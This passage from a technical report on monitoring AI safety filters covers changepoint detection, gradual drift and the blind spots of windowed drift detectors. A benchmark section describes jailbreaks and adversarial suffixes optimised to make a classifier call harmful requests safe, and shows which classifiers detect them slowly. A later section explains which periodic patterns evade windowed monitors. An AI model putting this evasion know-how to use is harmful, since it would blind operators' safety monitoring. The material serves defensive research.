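Ville's inequality limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm. CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts instead control the average run length, which is the average time until a false alarm. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas point out that a monitor with a finite average run length is certain to raise a false alarm eventually, because any chance of running forever without one would make the average infinite.

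A long average run length can also hide early false alarms. A monitor that raises a false alarm at the first observation half the time, and at observation 40,000 otherwise, has an average run length of about 20,000. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove a stronger guarantee for their method. With a target run length of 20,000, it has at most a 5% chance of raising a false alarm in the first 1,000 observations.

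The better choice depends on what happens after a false alarm. With a million prompts a day, an average run length of 20,000 means about 50 false alarms daily. That is acceptable if each one triggers a quick automatic check, but not if it triggers retraining.

A monitor that limits its chance of ever raising a false alarm takes longer to detect a change the longer the stream has been running. It has to spread a fixed allowance of, say, 1% over an unlimited number of possible changepoints, so later ones get less of it and need stronger evidence. According to Bhattacharyya and Ramdas, the best achievable delay for a late change at time τ is about ln(τ) / D, so the delay doubles if the change comes after a million observations instead of a thousand.

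### Why a long quiet period slows the response

Raising an alarm when the gambler's wealth reaches 100 performs much worse than this after a long period without a change. Without a change, the wealth typically shrinks, and its expected value stays at 1 only because of rare, enormous wins. With the filter's bet, the natural logarithm of the wealth falls by 0.37 per prompt on average, so after 1,000 prompts of the old mix the wealth is typically about 10⁻¹⁶⁰.

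When long prompts then become common, the wealth starts to grow. But the monitor adds each new long prompt's score to those it compares later prompts with, so long prompts gradually stop being unusual. After about 280 prompts of the new mix, the wealth starts to shrink again. By then it has typically grown by a factor of 10²², but only to about 10⁻¹³⁸. The monitor will almost certainly never detect the change, although the share of long prompts has risen fivefold.

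Vovk and colleagues call this loss of growth "decay", and they solve the problem of lost wealth by applying CUSUM to the martingale. The monitor compares the current wealth with its lowest earlier value:

C_n = f(p_n) · max(C_{n−1}, 1), with C_0 = 1.

Only growth since the low point counts, so earlier losses do not matter. With a threshold of 20,000, the filter's monitor would now need about 21 prompts, only slightly more than the 19 it would need if both distributions were known. Decay has little effect over so few prompts. Replacing the maximum with a sum gives a conformal version of Shiryaev–Roberts.

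The Simple Jumper makes smaller bets and so loses wealth more slowly, but its median wealth after a million quiet observations is still 10⁻¹⁷²⁰. Vovk and colleagues estimate that the simple rule remains competitive for roughly the first 1,000 observations. This fits their wine experiment, where the monitor had processed only 1,000 white wines before the change and conformal CUSUM detected it no faster than the simple rule. They also warn that after nearly 200,000 quiet observations the wealth becomes too small for a computer to store directly, which distorts the results. The formula for C_n avoids this problem because it never uses the wealth itself.

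Comparing the wealth with its low point, as CUSUM does, can still detect a change slowly when the gambler holds several bets. During a quiet period, bets lose at different rates, so almost all the remaining wealth may end up in the most cautious one. The bet that suits the new distribution may then hold a negligible share when the change comes, and CUSUM does not restore that share. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas construct examples in which the detection delay grows at least in proportion to the square root of the average run length instead of its logarithm. The Simple Jumper limits this problem by redistributing wealth at each step so that every bet holds at least a third of 1% of the total.

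Bhattacharyya and Ramdas instead start a new martingale at every observation, each with the original division of wealth, and take a weighted sum of them. If the weights add up to 1, the method limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, and if every weight is 1, it guarantees a minimum average run length. They also use recent p-values to learn which scores are more likely under the new distribution. For late changes, the method matches the classical delay of ln(average run length) / D to a first approximation, and it does not require knowledge of either distribution.

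In simulations of a jump of 1.2 standard deviations, restarting reduced the median delay by a factor of about 350 for the latest changepoints tested. These simulations used a simpler version of the method, with a fixed score and a single bet. The full method would be hard to run on a busy stream because the number of bets it updates grows with the square of the number of observations, reaching about 500,000 at the 1,000th prompt.

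No such method can reliably detect a change that comes too early. If only five prompts precede the change, the stream looks almost the same as one that had the new distribution from the start but began with five slightly unusual prompts. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that if a monitor has no information about the original distribution, it cannot both limit its chance of ever raising a false alarm and be certain to detect a change at a fixed changepoint. Developers can get around this by running source data through the monitor first, as in the wine experiment. They need far more source inputs than the expected delay, or decay will set in before the alarm. If the share of long prompts rises from 10% to 15%, the classical formula gives a delay of about 810 prompts, so 1,000 source prompts would probably be too few.

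### A benchmark on safety classifiers

Leong tested how quickly a monitor detects abrupt changes in the inputs of four safety classifiers. Two, DeBERTa and Text-Moderation, are 86-million-parameter models that Leong fine-tuned for the task. Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma are language models with 8 and 9 billion parameters. Each stream consisted of 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 prompts of one of five new kinds. Leong ran every combination of classifier and kind of prompt with 20 random seeds and two window sizes, for a total of 800 runs.

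After each prompt, the monitor used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic to compare the classifier's most recent 100 or 200 harmfulness scores with the first 100 or 200 in the stream. Leong ran the monitor on 50 streams without a change, recorded the highest KS value in each, and set the threshold at the 97th percentile of these maxima. This accounts for the overlap between successive windows, which ordinary KS thresholds do not.

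Leong counted a run as a success only if the monitor raised its first alarm after the change and raised none on a matching stream without a change. By this measure it succeeded in 694 of the 800 runs, or 86.8%. It raised an alarm in every stream that changed, so the other 106 runs failed because of false alarms, not missed changes. The mean delay was 39.7 prompts with a window of 100 and 45.6 with a window of 200. The average over both windows ranged from about 24 to 94 prompts:

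| New prompts | DeBERTa | Text-Moderation | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrased harmful requests | 28 | 35 | 70 | 86 |
| Harmful requests in mixed language | 32 | 33 | 94 | 83 |
| Harmful requests within long texts | 25 | 30 | 47 | 44 |
| Jailbreaks from public collections | 24 | 25 | 42 | 28 |
| Requests with adversarial suffixes | 37 | 25 | 28 | 28 |

The adversarial suffixes are strings of text that Leong optimised to make DeBERTa classify harmful requests as safe. They were the slowest change to detect with DeBERTa but the fastest with Llama Guard. The delay therefore depends on both the classifier and the change, so a deployer can't assume that a monitor tested on one classifier will be as fast on another.

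The fastest delays are probably close to the minimum for this design. In a related test with a window of 100, the threshold was a gap of 0.292. Each new prompt can widen the gap by at most 0.01, so even a complete change of traffic would take about 30 prompts to cross the threshold, or slightly fewer if chance differences had already opened a gap. CUSUM has no such minimum, because a single prompt that is very unlikely under the old distribution can trigger it.

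The false-alarm rate would be too high for a busy filter. The monitor raised an alarm in 5.6% of the unchanged streams. Each stream was only 500 prompts long, and the monitor did not check for a change until its window had filled, which took the first 200 or 400 prompts. That suggests a false alarm every few thousand prompts, though the estimate is rough, partly because Leong used some of the same prompts to set the thresholds. When Leong tested DeBERTa on a more varied mixture of harmless prompts, including code and creative writing, the false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Setting the threshold on that mixture reduced the rate to 2.6%.

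Leong also tried a betting approach that compares each score with a fixed set of scores from 500 harmless prompts and starts a new martingale at every prompt, keeping the latest 50. The fixed set prevents decay because new prompts never join it, but it also weakens the guarantee. If the 500 scores are unrepresentative, they distort every p-value in the same direction, and Leong does not prove a limit on false alarms over a long stream. In practice, this monitor raised false alarms in at most 1% of unchanged streams for each classifier, compared with 2% to 9.5% for the KS monitor. It detected every change for the two small classifiers, but only 57% to 77% of changes for the two large ones.

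A different betting test, which tracks the average score, detected the change in all 120 streams Leong tried it on. Its mean delay was 35.7 prompts, compared with 27.5 for the KS monitor given the same 500 reference scores.

The benchmark's main limitation is that its new prompts were mostly harmful, while its reference prompts were harmless. A safety classifier is built to score these two groups differently, so the monitor had a much easier task than detecting a change in the style or length of ordinary prompts. The change also altered how often prompts were harmful, so it was not a pure covariate shift. Leong describes the results as measuring how well the monitor detects an artificial change in scores, not how well it detects a loss of accuracy. The long texts were an exception to the mostly harmful new prompts, because the software cut every prompt to its first 1,000 characters. In 200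 of the 300 long texts, this removed the harmful request and left only the harmless text around it, so the delays of 25 to 47 prompts in that row mostly measure how quickly the monitor detected harmless text.

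## Why gradual drift is harder to detect

After a jump, each new input provides, on average, the same amount of evidence that the distribution has changed. During gradual drift, the first new inputs look almost exactly like the old ones, so they provide very little evidence.

### How evidence builds up during a drift

Suppose a monitor reads independent measurements from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Then a drift begins, and the mean rises by r with each observation, so it stands at rk after k observations. A mean of μ provides μ²/2 of evidence per observation on average, so the kth observation contributes (rk)²/2. After t observations the total is

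(r²/2) · (1² + 2² + … + t²) ≈ r²t³/6.

As with a jump, the alarm comes roughly when the evidence reaches the logarithm of the average run length. Solving for t gives

delay ≈ (6 · ln(average run length) / r²)^(1/3).

With an average run length of 20,000, the results are:

| Rise per observation | Delay | Drift at the alarm | Drift summed over the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 390 | 0.39 | 76 |
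| 0.0001 | 1,810 | 0.18 | 164 |
| 0.00001 | 8,400 | 0.084 | 353 |

The last column adds up the drift at every observation before the alarm, which comes to rt²/2. If a model's error rate rises in proportion to the drift, the number of extra mistakes is proportional to this sum. Slower drift then causes more mistakes in total, even though it is smaller when the monitor detects it. Drift that is 100 times slower takes about 22 times longer to detect and is only 4.6 times smaller at the alarm.

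A sudden jump to 0.39 would take about 130 observations to detect, a third of the 390 needed to detect the gradual drift, which has reached 0.39 by then. This ratio is the same at any drift speed, because the evidence from t observations of drift, r²t³/6, is a third of what t observations at the final level would provide. Only an eighth of the drift's evidence comes from the first half of the observations.

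Suppose the share of long prompts sent to the safety filter rises steadily from 10% to 50% over a million prompts. By the same formula, the alarm comes after about 32,000 prompts, when the share has reached 11.3% and the filter has made about 37 more mistakes than it would have made on the old mix. If the share jumped to 50% at once, the alarm would come after 19 prompts, and the filter would have made one or two extra mistakes by then.

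If inputs move at a constant speed in a direction where the model's score has a constant slope, Landers's bound depends on the total distance the inputs travel. A slow drift over a long deployment can therefore change the loss as much as a fast drift over a short one.

### When the form of the drift is known

The formula for the delay assumes that developers know the original distribution and how the drift will unfold once it starts. Liang, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli (2021), in *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations*, study this problem for any pattern of change. They define a growth function g(n), the total Kullback–Leibler divergence over the first n observations after the change. As the average run length becomes very large, the shortest achievable worst-case delay is approximately the n at which

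g(n) = ln(average run length).

For a jump, g(n) = D · n, which gives the classical formula. For a steady drift, g(n) ≈ r²n³/6. If the mean grows exponentially, as case numbers do at the start of an epidemic wave, evidence accumulates so fast that the detection delay grows only with the logarithm of the evidence required.

Detecting gradual drift takes more computation than ordinary CUSUM. After a jump, an input's density ratio doesn't depend on when the jump happened, so one running total is enough. During a drift, the ratio also depends on how long ago the drift began, so the monitor has to keep a separate sum for each possible starting point. Liang and colleagues keep sums only for a window of recent starting points. The window has to be longer than the expected detection delay, or the monitor will discard the true starting point before its sum reaches the threshold.

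If developers know the form of the drift but not its speed, the monitor can calculate each sum using the speed that best fits the data. Liang and colleagues prove that this method achieves the same delay, to a first approximation, for very long run lengths. The method still requires a correct family of drifts, such as straight lines of unknown slope.

Their theory also covers changes that fade as the distribution returns to its original state. A monitor can still detect such a change if the divergence falls slowly enough, such as 1/√n. If it falls as 1/n, total evidence grows only as ln n, and detection becomes extremely poor. The evidence would then reach ln(20,000) only after roughly 20,000 observations, which is about the average wait for a false alarm.

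### Using a test built for jumps

Developers who don't know the form of a drift can use a detector designed for jumps. A CUSUM tuned to a jump of size δ adds δx − δ²/2 for each observation x. During a drift, its total starts to climb when the mean passes δ/2, which happens after δ/(2r) observations. After another s observations it has gained about δrs²/2. If b is the threshold, and random fluctuations are ignored, the delay is therefore

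δ/(2r) + √(2b/(δr)).

Tuning a CUSUM for the wrong size of change delays detection much more than tuning it for the wrong shape. With a threshold of 9.9 and a drift of 0.001 per observation, the best choice is to tune it for a jump of δ = 0.27, which gives a delay of about 406 observations. A monitor designed for exactly this drift would need 390. The CUSUM's delay is 4% longer at any speed of drift, provided that the developers choose the best δ for that speed. If they keep δ = 0.27 and the drift is only 0.00001 per observation, the delay is about 16,200 observations, compared with 8,400 for a monitor designed for that drift. Changing δ to 0.058 would reduce the CUSUM's delay to about 8,700.

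Simulations by Hudecová and Kirch (2025), in *Detection of Mean Changes in Partially Observed Functional Data*, support this. Each of their observations is a whole curve, such as a day's pollution levels, and they test a complete sequence of curves for a change in the mean. They compared a test built for jumps with one built for a steady rise. The rises they simulated had three different shapes but all ended at the same size. These are the detection rates for sequences of 80 fully observed curves:

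| Shape of the rise | Start a quarter of the way through: jump test | Gradual test | Start three quarters of the way through: jump test | Gradual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast at first | 98% | 99% | 91% | 86% |
| Steady | 98% | 98% | 72% | 69% |
| Slow at first | 92% | 95% | 44% | 37% |

The jump test did slightly worse than the gradual test on early changes and better on late ones, even when the true change was the steady rise the gradual test was designed to detect. Hudecová and Kirch think this is partly because they gave the gradual test approximate weights to save computing time. With only 20 curves, the gradual test usually did better on late changes too.

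The shape of the change affected detection much more than the choice of test did. Among late changes, the jump test detected 91% of those that rose quickly at first and 44% of those that rose slowly, although both kinds reached the same final size.

Hudecová and Kirch also applied the tests to 19 years of butterfly counts from a site in the United Kingdom. With the same weighting parameter, the jump test gave a p-value between 0.0005 and 0.002, while the gradual test usually gave one between 0.01 and 0.05. Nobody knows the true shape of that change, so the result doesn't show which test suited it better.

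Kirch, Ranošová and Wendler (2026), in *Fully Functional Weighted Testing for Abrupt and Gradual Location Changes*, explain why a jump test can detect a gradual change. The test compares the average before and after every possible split of the sequence. If the mean isn't constant, at least one split produces a difference. They prove that, with enough data, both jump tests and gradual-change tests detect a wide range of changes with a probability approaching 1, even if the change doesn't have the shape the test assumes. If developers first reduce the data to a few dimensions, enough of the change must remain in those dimensions for the tests to detect it.

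The theorem concerns very large samples, and Kirch and colleagues note that a jump test may not be the most powerful test for gradual trends. These studies also test complete sequences, so they don't measure how soon a monitor would raise an alarm on a live stream.

### Fixed and sliding references

In practice, developers have to estimate the original mean from a reference sample. With 1,000 observations, the estimate has a standard error of 0.03. An error of that size hardly matters for a drift that reaches 0.39 before the alarm. It matters more for the slowest drift in the first table, which reaches only 0.084, less than three standard errors.

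A monitor sensitive enough to catch the slowest drift may raise a false alarm simply because of error in the estimated reference mean. If the estimate is two standard errors too low, a CUSUM tuned to a jump of 0.058 will typically raise an alarm after about 5,000 observations, even though nothing has changed. The developers would need about 14,000 reference observations to reduce the standard error to a tenth of 0.084.

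Leong found that reference size strongly affected detection in an experiment with the DeBERTa safety classifier. The share of paraphrased harmful requests in the stream rose gradually to 30% over 50 prompts. A KS monitor that used the first 100 scores as its reference detected the change in 4 of 10 streams. With a reference of 500 scores, it detected the change in all 10, with a mean delay of 72 prompts. A betting test that tracks the average score also detected all 10 but took 123 prompts. Leong had earlier concluded that the betting test was better at detecting weak changes, but withdrew this after giving both monitors the same reference data.

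A large fixed reference may also become outdated. Developers can avoid this by comparing each window of inputs with the window just before it, but then the reference drifts along with the data. The means of two adjacent windows of w observations differ by rw, while the standard error of the difference is √(2/w). The difference in standard errors is therefore

r · w^(3/2) / √2.

If the mean drifts by 0.001 standard deviations per observation, the means of consecutive 100-observation windows differ on average by only 0.7 standard errors, which could easily be due to chance. This difference stays just as small after 10,000 observations, even though the mean has by then moved 10 standard deviations.

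Windows of 500 observations differ by 7.9 standard errors, which is easy to detect. But if the drift is 0.00001 per observation, the difference is only 0.08 standard errors, and the developers would need about 6,800 observations in each window for it to reach 4 standard errors.

Leaving a gap between the windows also helps. If the centres of two windows of 100 are 1,000 observations apart, a drift of 0.001 produces a difference of about 7 standard errors. A reference that keeps every past observation is another compromise. Its mean moves at most half as far as a steady drift, so the difference keeps growing, though more slowly than with a fixed reference.

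In the safety-classifier benchmark, Leong froze the reference so that it would not adapt to the changes it was meant to detect. For long deployments, Leong instead recommends a rolling reference, because harmless traffic can drift too. But a rolling reference can also absorb a slow, harmful change. Developers could run a sliding comparison for sudden changes alongside a fixed one for slow drift, and replace the fixed reference only after checking the new traffic.

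### Low rates and short ramps

A drift that has only just begun resembles a small jump. To test how small a jump different monitors could detect, Leong simulated streams in which a constant share of the scores, from 4% to 30%, suddenly came from harmful prompts, with 20 streams of 5,000 scores at each rate. Leong drew the harmful prompts' scores from a normal distribution based on DeBERTa's scores for paraphrased harmful requests, cut off at the ends of the score range.

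The comparison included KS with a window of 100, CUSUM, and an exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) that gives each new score a weight of 5% and gradually reduces the influence of older scores.

| Monitor | Lowest share detected at least 80% of the time | Delay at that share | Delay at a share of 12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| KS | 20% | 365 | 1,421 |
| CUSUM | 4% | 931 | 88 |
| EWMA | 4% | 917 | 97 |

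At 12%, KS detected only 55% of the changes, while CUSUM detected all of them. The true limits for CUSUM and EWMA may be below 4%, the lowest rate Leong tested.

KS does badly here because it is applied to one window at a time. At a rate of 4%, a window of 100 scores contains about four from harmful prompts. These move the KS statistic by at most about 0.04, which is less than the usual chance variation between samples of this size. CUSUM adds up the weak evidence from thousands of scores. Its detection delay was 10.6 times as long at 4% as at 12%, close to the factor of 9 expected if delay is inversely proportional to the square of the size of the change.

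KS detected less than CUSUM and EWMA despite raising more false alarms, so a stricter threshold does not explain its weaker detection. Leong aimed for false alarms in 5% of unchanged streams, but the measured rates were 8% for KS, 6% for CUSUM and 4% for EWMA. However, all three monitors started exactly when the change occurred, and the scores imitated only one classifier and one kind of harmful prompt.

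In separate experiments, Leong tested ramps, in which the share of harmful prompts rose over 50 prompts and then stayed constant. Each setting had 30 streams, built from DeBERTa's actual scores for paraphrased requests. Leong used the betting monitor that starts a new martingale at every prompt and keeps the latest 50.

| Final share of harmful prompts | Betting monitor | KS, depending on how Leong set the threshold |
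|---|---|---|
| 15% | 60% | 33–57% |
| 20% | 93% | 67–87% |
| 25% | 100% | 93–100% |
| 30% | 100% | 100% |

The betting monitor's small advantage did not appear in other tests. With simulated scores for DeBERTa, KS detected 83% of the ramps that ended at 15%, while the betting monitor detected 40%. For the classifier Llama Guard, KS detected 97% of the ramps that ended at 20%, while the betting monitor detected only 13%.

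These ramps were so short that they were close to jumps. Leong also lengthened a ramp from 50 to 200 prompts, using 10 streams for each length. The mean delay roughly doubled, from 94 to 210 prompts for KS with a 100-score reference and from 84 to 155 for the betting test that tracks the average score. KS missed one of the longer ramps. Changes in how people use a chatbot can take weeks and millions of prompts, and for drift that slow the formulas are a better guide than these experiments.

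### Ordinary variation in traffic

A monitor that can detect slow drift will also react to harmless fluctuations. In Leong's test on mixed harmless traffic, the KS false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%, mainly because of creative writing. DeBERTa scored 62% of the creative prompts as unsafe, and Leong removed those from the sample. The remaining creative prompts had low scores, but their distribution still differed from the reference.

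In one run on the mixed traffic, CUSUM's false-alarm rate rose to about 100%, but in another run of nominally the same experiment, it rose only from 6.1% to 6.6%. Leong does not reconcile the two results and makes no claim about how CUSUM performs on varied traffic. So although CUSUM detected a 4% contamination in simulation, it may be unusable on real traffic until developers have tested it there.

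More data does not necessarily solve this problem. Suppose the filter reads a million prompts a day, and the share of long prompts is rising by 0.1 percentage points a day. If nothing else changed, a monitor with an average run length of 1,000 days could detect the drift in about two days.

Now suppose the share also varies randomly from day to day, with a standard deviation of 1 point. Each day's fluctuation affects all of that day's prompts, so the day's average counts as a single observation. The drift is then 0.1 standard deviations per observation, and the formula gives a delay of 16 days, during which the share rises 1.6 points. Reading ten million prompts a day would make almost no difference, because the variation comes from daily fluctuations rather than from sampling prompts.

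### Testing for a deviation that matters

Real traffic is never perfectly stable, so developers may prefer an alarm only when it has moved far enough to matter. *Multiscale detection of practically significant changes in a gradually varying time series* (Bastian and Dette, 2025) develops a test for this. Its null hypothesis is that the mean never deviates from its average over an earlier period by more than a chosen amount Δ, rather than that the mean is constant. In the paper's main example, the earlier average is the pre-industrial global temperature and Δ is 1.5 °C, the figure in the Paris Agreement.

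The test examines every stretch of c consecutive observations after the benchmark period, from a minimum length upwards, and calculates

√c · (|benchmark mean − stretch mean| − Δ) − √(2 · ln(e·n/c)),

where n is the total number of observations and e is about 2.718. The statistic is the largest of these values. Short stretches can reveal a brief excursion beyond Δ, while long stretches average out more noise and can reveal a small but lasting one. The last term corrects for the large number of short stretches, which would otherwise dominate the maximum.

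The threshold depends on the long-run variance, which includes the correlations between neighbouring observations. This matters when one unusual hour of traffic tends to follow another.

As the sample size n grows, the probability of an alarm approaches 0 if the largest deviation is below Δ and 1 if it is above Δ. If the largest deviation is exactly Δ, the probability approaches the chosen false-alarm rate in the more refined version of the test. The simpler version is more cautious because its threshold allows for the least favourable pattern of deviations. Both versions can detect deviations that exceed Δ by an amount proportional to 1/√n. An earlier method needed a larger excess, a smoothly changing mean and a suitable smoothing width.

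The filter's developers could derive Δ from the increase in error they are willing to accept. Each additional percentage point of long prompts raises the filter's error rate by 0.18 points. If they can tolerate a 1-point rise, they can set Δ to 5.6 points, and they would then test for evidence that the share of long prompts had risen above 15.6%. This works only if the filter's error rates on short and long prompts have not changed.

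When no natural value of Δ exists, Bastian and Dette suggest using the data to find one. The statistic falls as Δ rises, so if the test rejects one value, it also rejects every smaller one. Developers can report the largest rejected value as evidence that the traffic has moved at least that far, with the same limit on false alarms.

The test applies to a completed series. Bastian and Dette distinguish this from quality control, where the aim is to detect a change as soon as possible. Developers who ran the test again after every new prompt would lose the guarantee on false alarms, as with any other batch test.

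### No single start date

After a jump, developers can collect target data from the changepoint onward. A drift has no such point, because each prompt comes from a slightly different mix. The usual CUSUM estimate of the changepoint, the last time the total was zero, is also misleading. With a drift of 0.001 per observation and a CUSUM tuned to a jump of 0.27, the total starts to climb only about 135 observations after the drift begins, and the observations after that still don't come from a single population.

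Suppose the share of long prompts rises steadily from 10% to 50% over 10,000 prompts, at which point the filter's error is 11%. The developers then estimate that error, and they can choose how many recent prompts to use as the target sample.

| Most recent prompts used | Average share of long prompts | Corrected error | Standard error from sampling these prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 30% | 7.4% | 0.08 points |
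| 2,000 | 46% | 10.3% | 0.20 points |
| 500 | 49% | 10.8% | 0.40 points |
| 100 | 49.8% | 11.0% | 0.90 points |

An estimate that uses all the data since the drift began varies the least but is the most biased. An estimate from a short window is nearly unbiased but varies widely. The window with the smallest expected squared error holds about 680 prompts. If the drift were 100 times slower, the best window would be about 22 times longer, so developers need to know how fast the drift is before they can choose the best window.

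## Which kinds of change can be detected and which cannot

A monitor with a suitable reference will eventually detect even a slow drift in the inputs if the drift becomes larger than the ordinary variation in traffic. Other changes do not affect the data that the monitor reads, so collecting more of that data or using a better test will not reveal them.

### Concept shift with unchanged inputs

Suppose a new company policy raises the filter's error rate on long prompts from 20% to 30%, while people keep sending the same mix of prompts. The filter's overall error rate rises from 3.8% to 4.8%, but a monitor without labels cannot detect the increase.

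To prove it, treat the monitor as a rule that takes the prompts received so far and either raises an alarm or waits. How often it raises an alarm depends only on how probable the prompts are. Summing the joint distribution over the outcomes gives the probability of a prompt x:

Σ_y P(x) · P(y|x) = P(x) · Σ_y P(y|x) = P(x).

The terms P(y|x) add up to 1 under either policy, so they drop out. Every sequence of independent prompts is therefore as likely after the policy change as before it, and a monitor is equally likely to raise an alarm. If the monitor has a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm, it also has a 1% chance of ever detecting the change. Adding the filter's scores or internal activations to the monitor doesn't help, because the filter computes them from the prompts.

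A change that leaves the inputs exactly the same is a special case. Cobb and Van Looveren argue that, unless there is a reason to expect such a case, it is a weaker assumption that a change will show up somewhere in the inputs. We can then tell from an alarm that something has changed, but not whether P(Y|X) has.

Developers also cannot determine the filter's error rate from unlabelled data alone. For any set of prompts, there is one P(Y|X) under which all the filter's answers are right and another under which they are all wrong. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of this in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Without assumptions about the classifier, developers can identify its target accuracy only if the labelled source distribution, the target inputs and their assumptions about the shift together leave a single possible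 P(Y|X) for the target. Assuming covariate shift meets this condition, because it means that P(Y|X) has not changed.

Garg and colleagues also propose an estimator that uses the model's confidence. It sets a threshold so that the share of source examples with confidence below it equals the source error rate, then uses the share of target inputs below the same threshold as the estimate of target error. On their benchmarks, it was two to four times as accurate as earlier methods, but they acknowledge that it must fail on some shifts. The policy change is one of these shifts. It doesn't change the filter's confidence, so the estimate would remain at 3.8%.

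### One change in the inputs, several explanations

When the inputs do change, developers still have to decide what kind of shift they are dealing with. Suppose the filter's source data break down as follows, which matches its error rates of 2% on short prompts and 20% on long ones:

| Prompts | Share of source data | Filter's error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless, short | 85.5% | 1% |
| Harmless, long | 4.5% | 9% |
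| Harmful, short | 4.5% | 21% |
| Harmful, long | 5.5% | 29% |

The monitor records only prompt length, and the share of long prompts rises from 10% to 15%. Under covariate shift, the filter still errs on 2% of short prompts and 20% of long ones, so its error becomes 0.85 × 2% + 0.15 × 20% = 4.7%. Label shift would cause the same rise if harmful prompts went from 10% to 20% of the traffic, because 55% of harmful prompts and 5% of harmless ones are long. The filter errs on 25.4% of harmful prompts and 1.4% of harmless ones, so its error would be 0.2 × 25.4% + 0.8 × 1.4% = 6.2%. A mixture of the two shifts could produce any error in between.

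Recording whole prompts instead of lengths rules out some explanations, but no unlabelled monitor can distinguish a label shift from a covariate shift that produces the same prompts. Every label shift has such a counterpart, which combines its distribution of prompts with the old P(Y|X). Unlabelled data can sometimes rule out a pure label shift. In this example, label shift can't raise the share of long prompts above 55%, so a higher share would rule it out. But as long as the source data contain every sort of input in the target, unlabelled data can never confirm or rule out covariate shift. Developers who reweight without labels are therefore relying on an assumption they haven't tested.

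Garg and colleagues illustrate the problem with two overlapping normal distributions, one for each class, whose proportions change. Weighting by input and weighting by class then generally give different error estimates, although the two can coincide in symmetric cases. *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* (2022) also notes that estimates made under the two assumptions tend to differ noticeably. It analyses a broader model that covers both kinds of shift, but describing the target under that model requires the target's class frequencies as well as its inputs.

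The choice matters less when the input almost determines the outcome. If every prompt is either clearly harmful or clearly harmless, a rise in harmful prompts leaves P(Y|X) unchanged, so it is both a label shift and a covariate shift. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* notes that the usual definitions overlap and avoids the ambiguity by requiring P(X|Y) to change under covariate shift.

Assuming label shift can speed up detection. Evans and G'Sell (2021), in *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift*, give the example of a dengue outbreak, in which more patients have the disease but its symptoms stay the same. If the share of harmful prompts changes from π to π′ in the same way, the density ratio is

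w(x) = [π′/π − (1 − π′)/(1 − π)] · P(harmful|x) + (1 − π′)/(1 − π).

A classifier estimates P(harmful|x) under the old distribution, so CUSUM or the Shiryaev–Roberts sum can use its scores directly. If the new share of harmful prompts, π′, is unknown, the monitor averages over possible values. If the share rises from 10% to 20%, the likelihood ratio of the new distribution to the old is 2 for a certainly harmful prompt and 0.89 for a certainly harmless one.

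With an average run length of 20,000, the classical formula gives a delay of about 220 prompts for a perfect classifier. A monitor that records only the filter's decision to flag or pass each prompt would have a delay of about 360 prompts, and one that records only length would have a delay of about 810. The alarm still doesn't confirm the assumption, because scores would also rise if security researchers began pasting in harmless prompts that resemble attacks.

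### Recurring changes and the length of the window

Most monitors compare two windows of data. In *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection*, Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2025) determined which changes these comparisons miss. They assume that each window contains unlimited data, which eliminates sampling error, and that the monitor uses a distance that is zero only for identical distributions. Under these assumptions, the monitor misses a change exactly when the two windows have the same average distribution in every comparison it makes.

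Let f(t) be the share of long prompts at time t, and let the monitor compare each window of length l with the one just before it. If f repeats with period l, every window covers one complete cycle, wherever it starts, so the averages always agree. The converse also holds. If adjacent windows always have the same average, the integral of f from t − l to t equals its integral from t to t + l for every t. Differentiating both sides gives

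f(t) − f(t − l) = f(t + l) − f(t).

So at each point in the cycle, f changes by the same amount from one cycle to the next. A share can't go below 0 or above 1, so on an endless stream that amount must be zero, and f has period l. On a finite stream, the monitor can also miss a cycle that gradually changes shape, if increases at some hours cancel decreases at others.

The reference determines which changes the monitor misses:

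| Reference for a current window of length l | Changes the monitor misses |
|---|---|
| The window of length l just before it | Any pattern with period l |
| A fixed period at the start | Any pattern with period l after that period, if its average matches the reference |
| All earlier data | Changes within the initial reference, if the distribution then stays constant at its earlier average |

Suppose the share of long prompts rises from 5% to 15% and falls back every day. The filter's error then varies between 2.9% and 4.7%, but a monitor that compares one day with the next never raises an alarm. That may be acceptable, since the daily average stays at 3.8%. If the cycle begins while the monitor is running, one window covers only part of a cycle, so the monitor could briefly detect it.

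These blind spots depend only on the windows, so using several window lengths can remove them, but a better distance measure can't. A pattern that both 24-hour and 25-hour windows miss must repeat every hour, so using the two together detects a daily cycle. Adding a seven-day window to the 24-hour one wouldn't help, because a daily cycle also repeats every week. Monitors that update once per block of data also miss any change within a block that leaves the block's average the same.

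Hinder and colleagues tested the theorem on artificial streams of 1,000 samples, with current windows of 100 samples and an MMD permutation test. They ran each combination of stream and reference 500 times. These are some of the results:

| Pattern | Sliding reference | First 100 samples | First 150 samples | All earlier data, starting with 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats every 100 samples | Missed | Missed | Detected | Detected |
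| Varies at random for 100 samples, then stays constant | Detected | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Varies at random for 100 samples, then repeats every 100 | Detected | Missed | Detected | Detected |

The smallest p-value anywhere in the stream was above 0.25 in about 90% of runs for cases marked "missed" in the table, and practically zero in at least 90% of runs for cases marked "detected". A fixed reference of 150 samples reveals the repeating pattern because it covers one and a half cycles, so its average differs from that of a full cycle. The results departed from the theory in only one of the 25 combinations. The researchers designed these patterns to evade the monitor and caution that such patterns may be numerically unstable.

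Developers can also deliberately use a blind spot to ignore a cycle they expect. Hinder and colleagues looked for a leak in a water distribution network using pressure measurements, which follow daily and weekly cycles in demand. The detector picked out weekends when they used one-day windows, but mainly the leak when they used one-week windows. They also tried windows of six and a half days to show that the difference did not come from an unstable algorithm. The demonstration used only one network and did not include detection rates.

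A filter monitor with one-week windows would also ignore weekends, but it would miss an attacker who was active every Saturday. Cobb and Van Looveren describe a more selective approach, in which developers record a context variable, such as the time of day, and test only for differences that the context does not explain. The monitor compares night-time prompts with earlier night-time prompts, so an unusual night can still raise an alarm.

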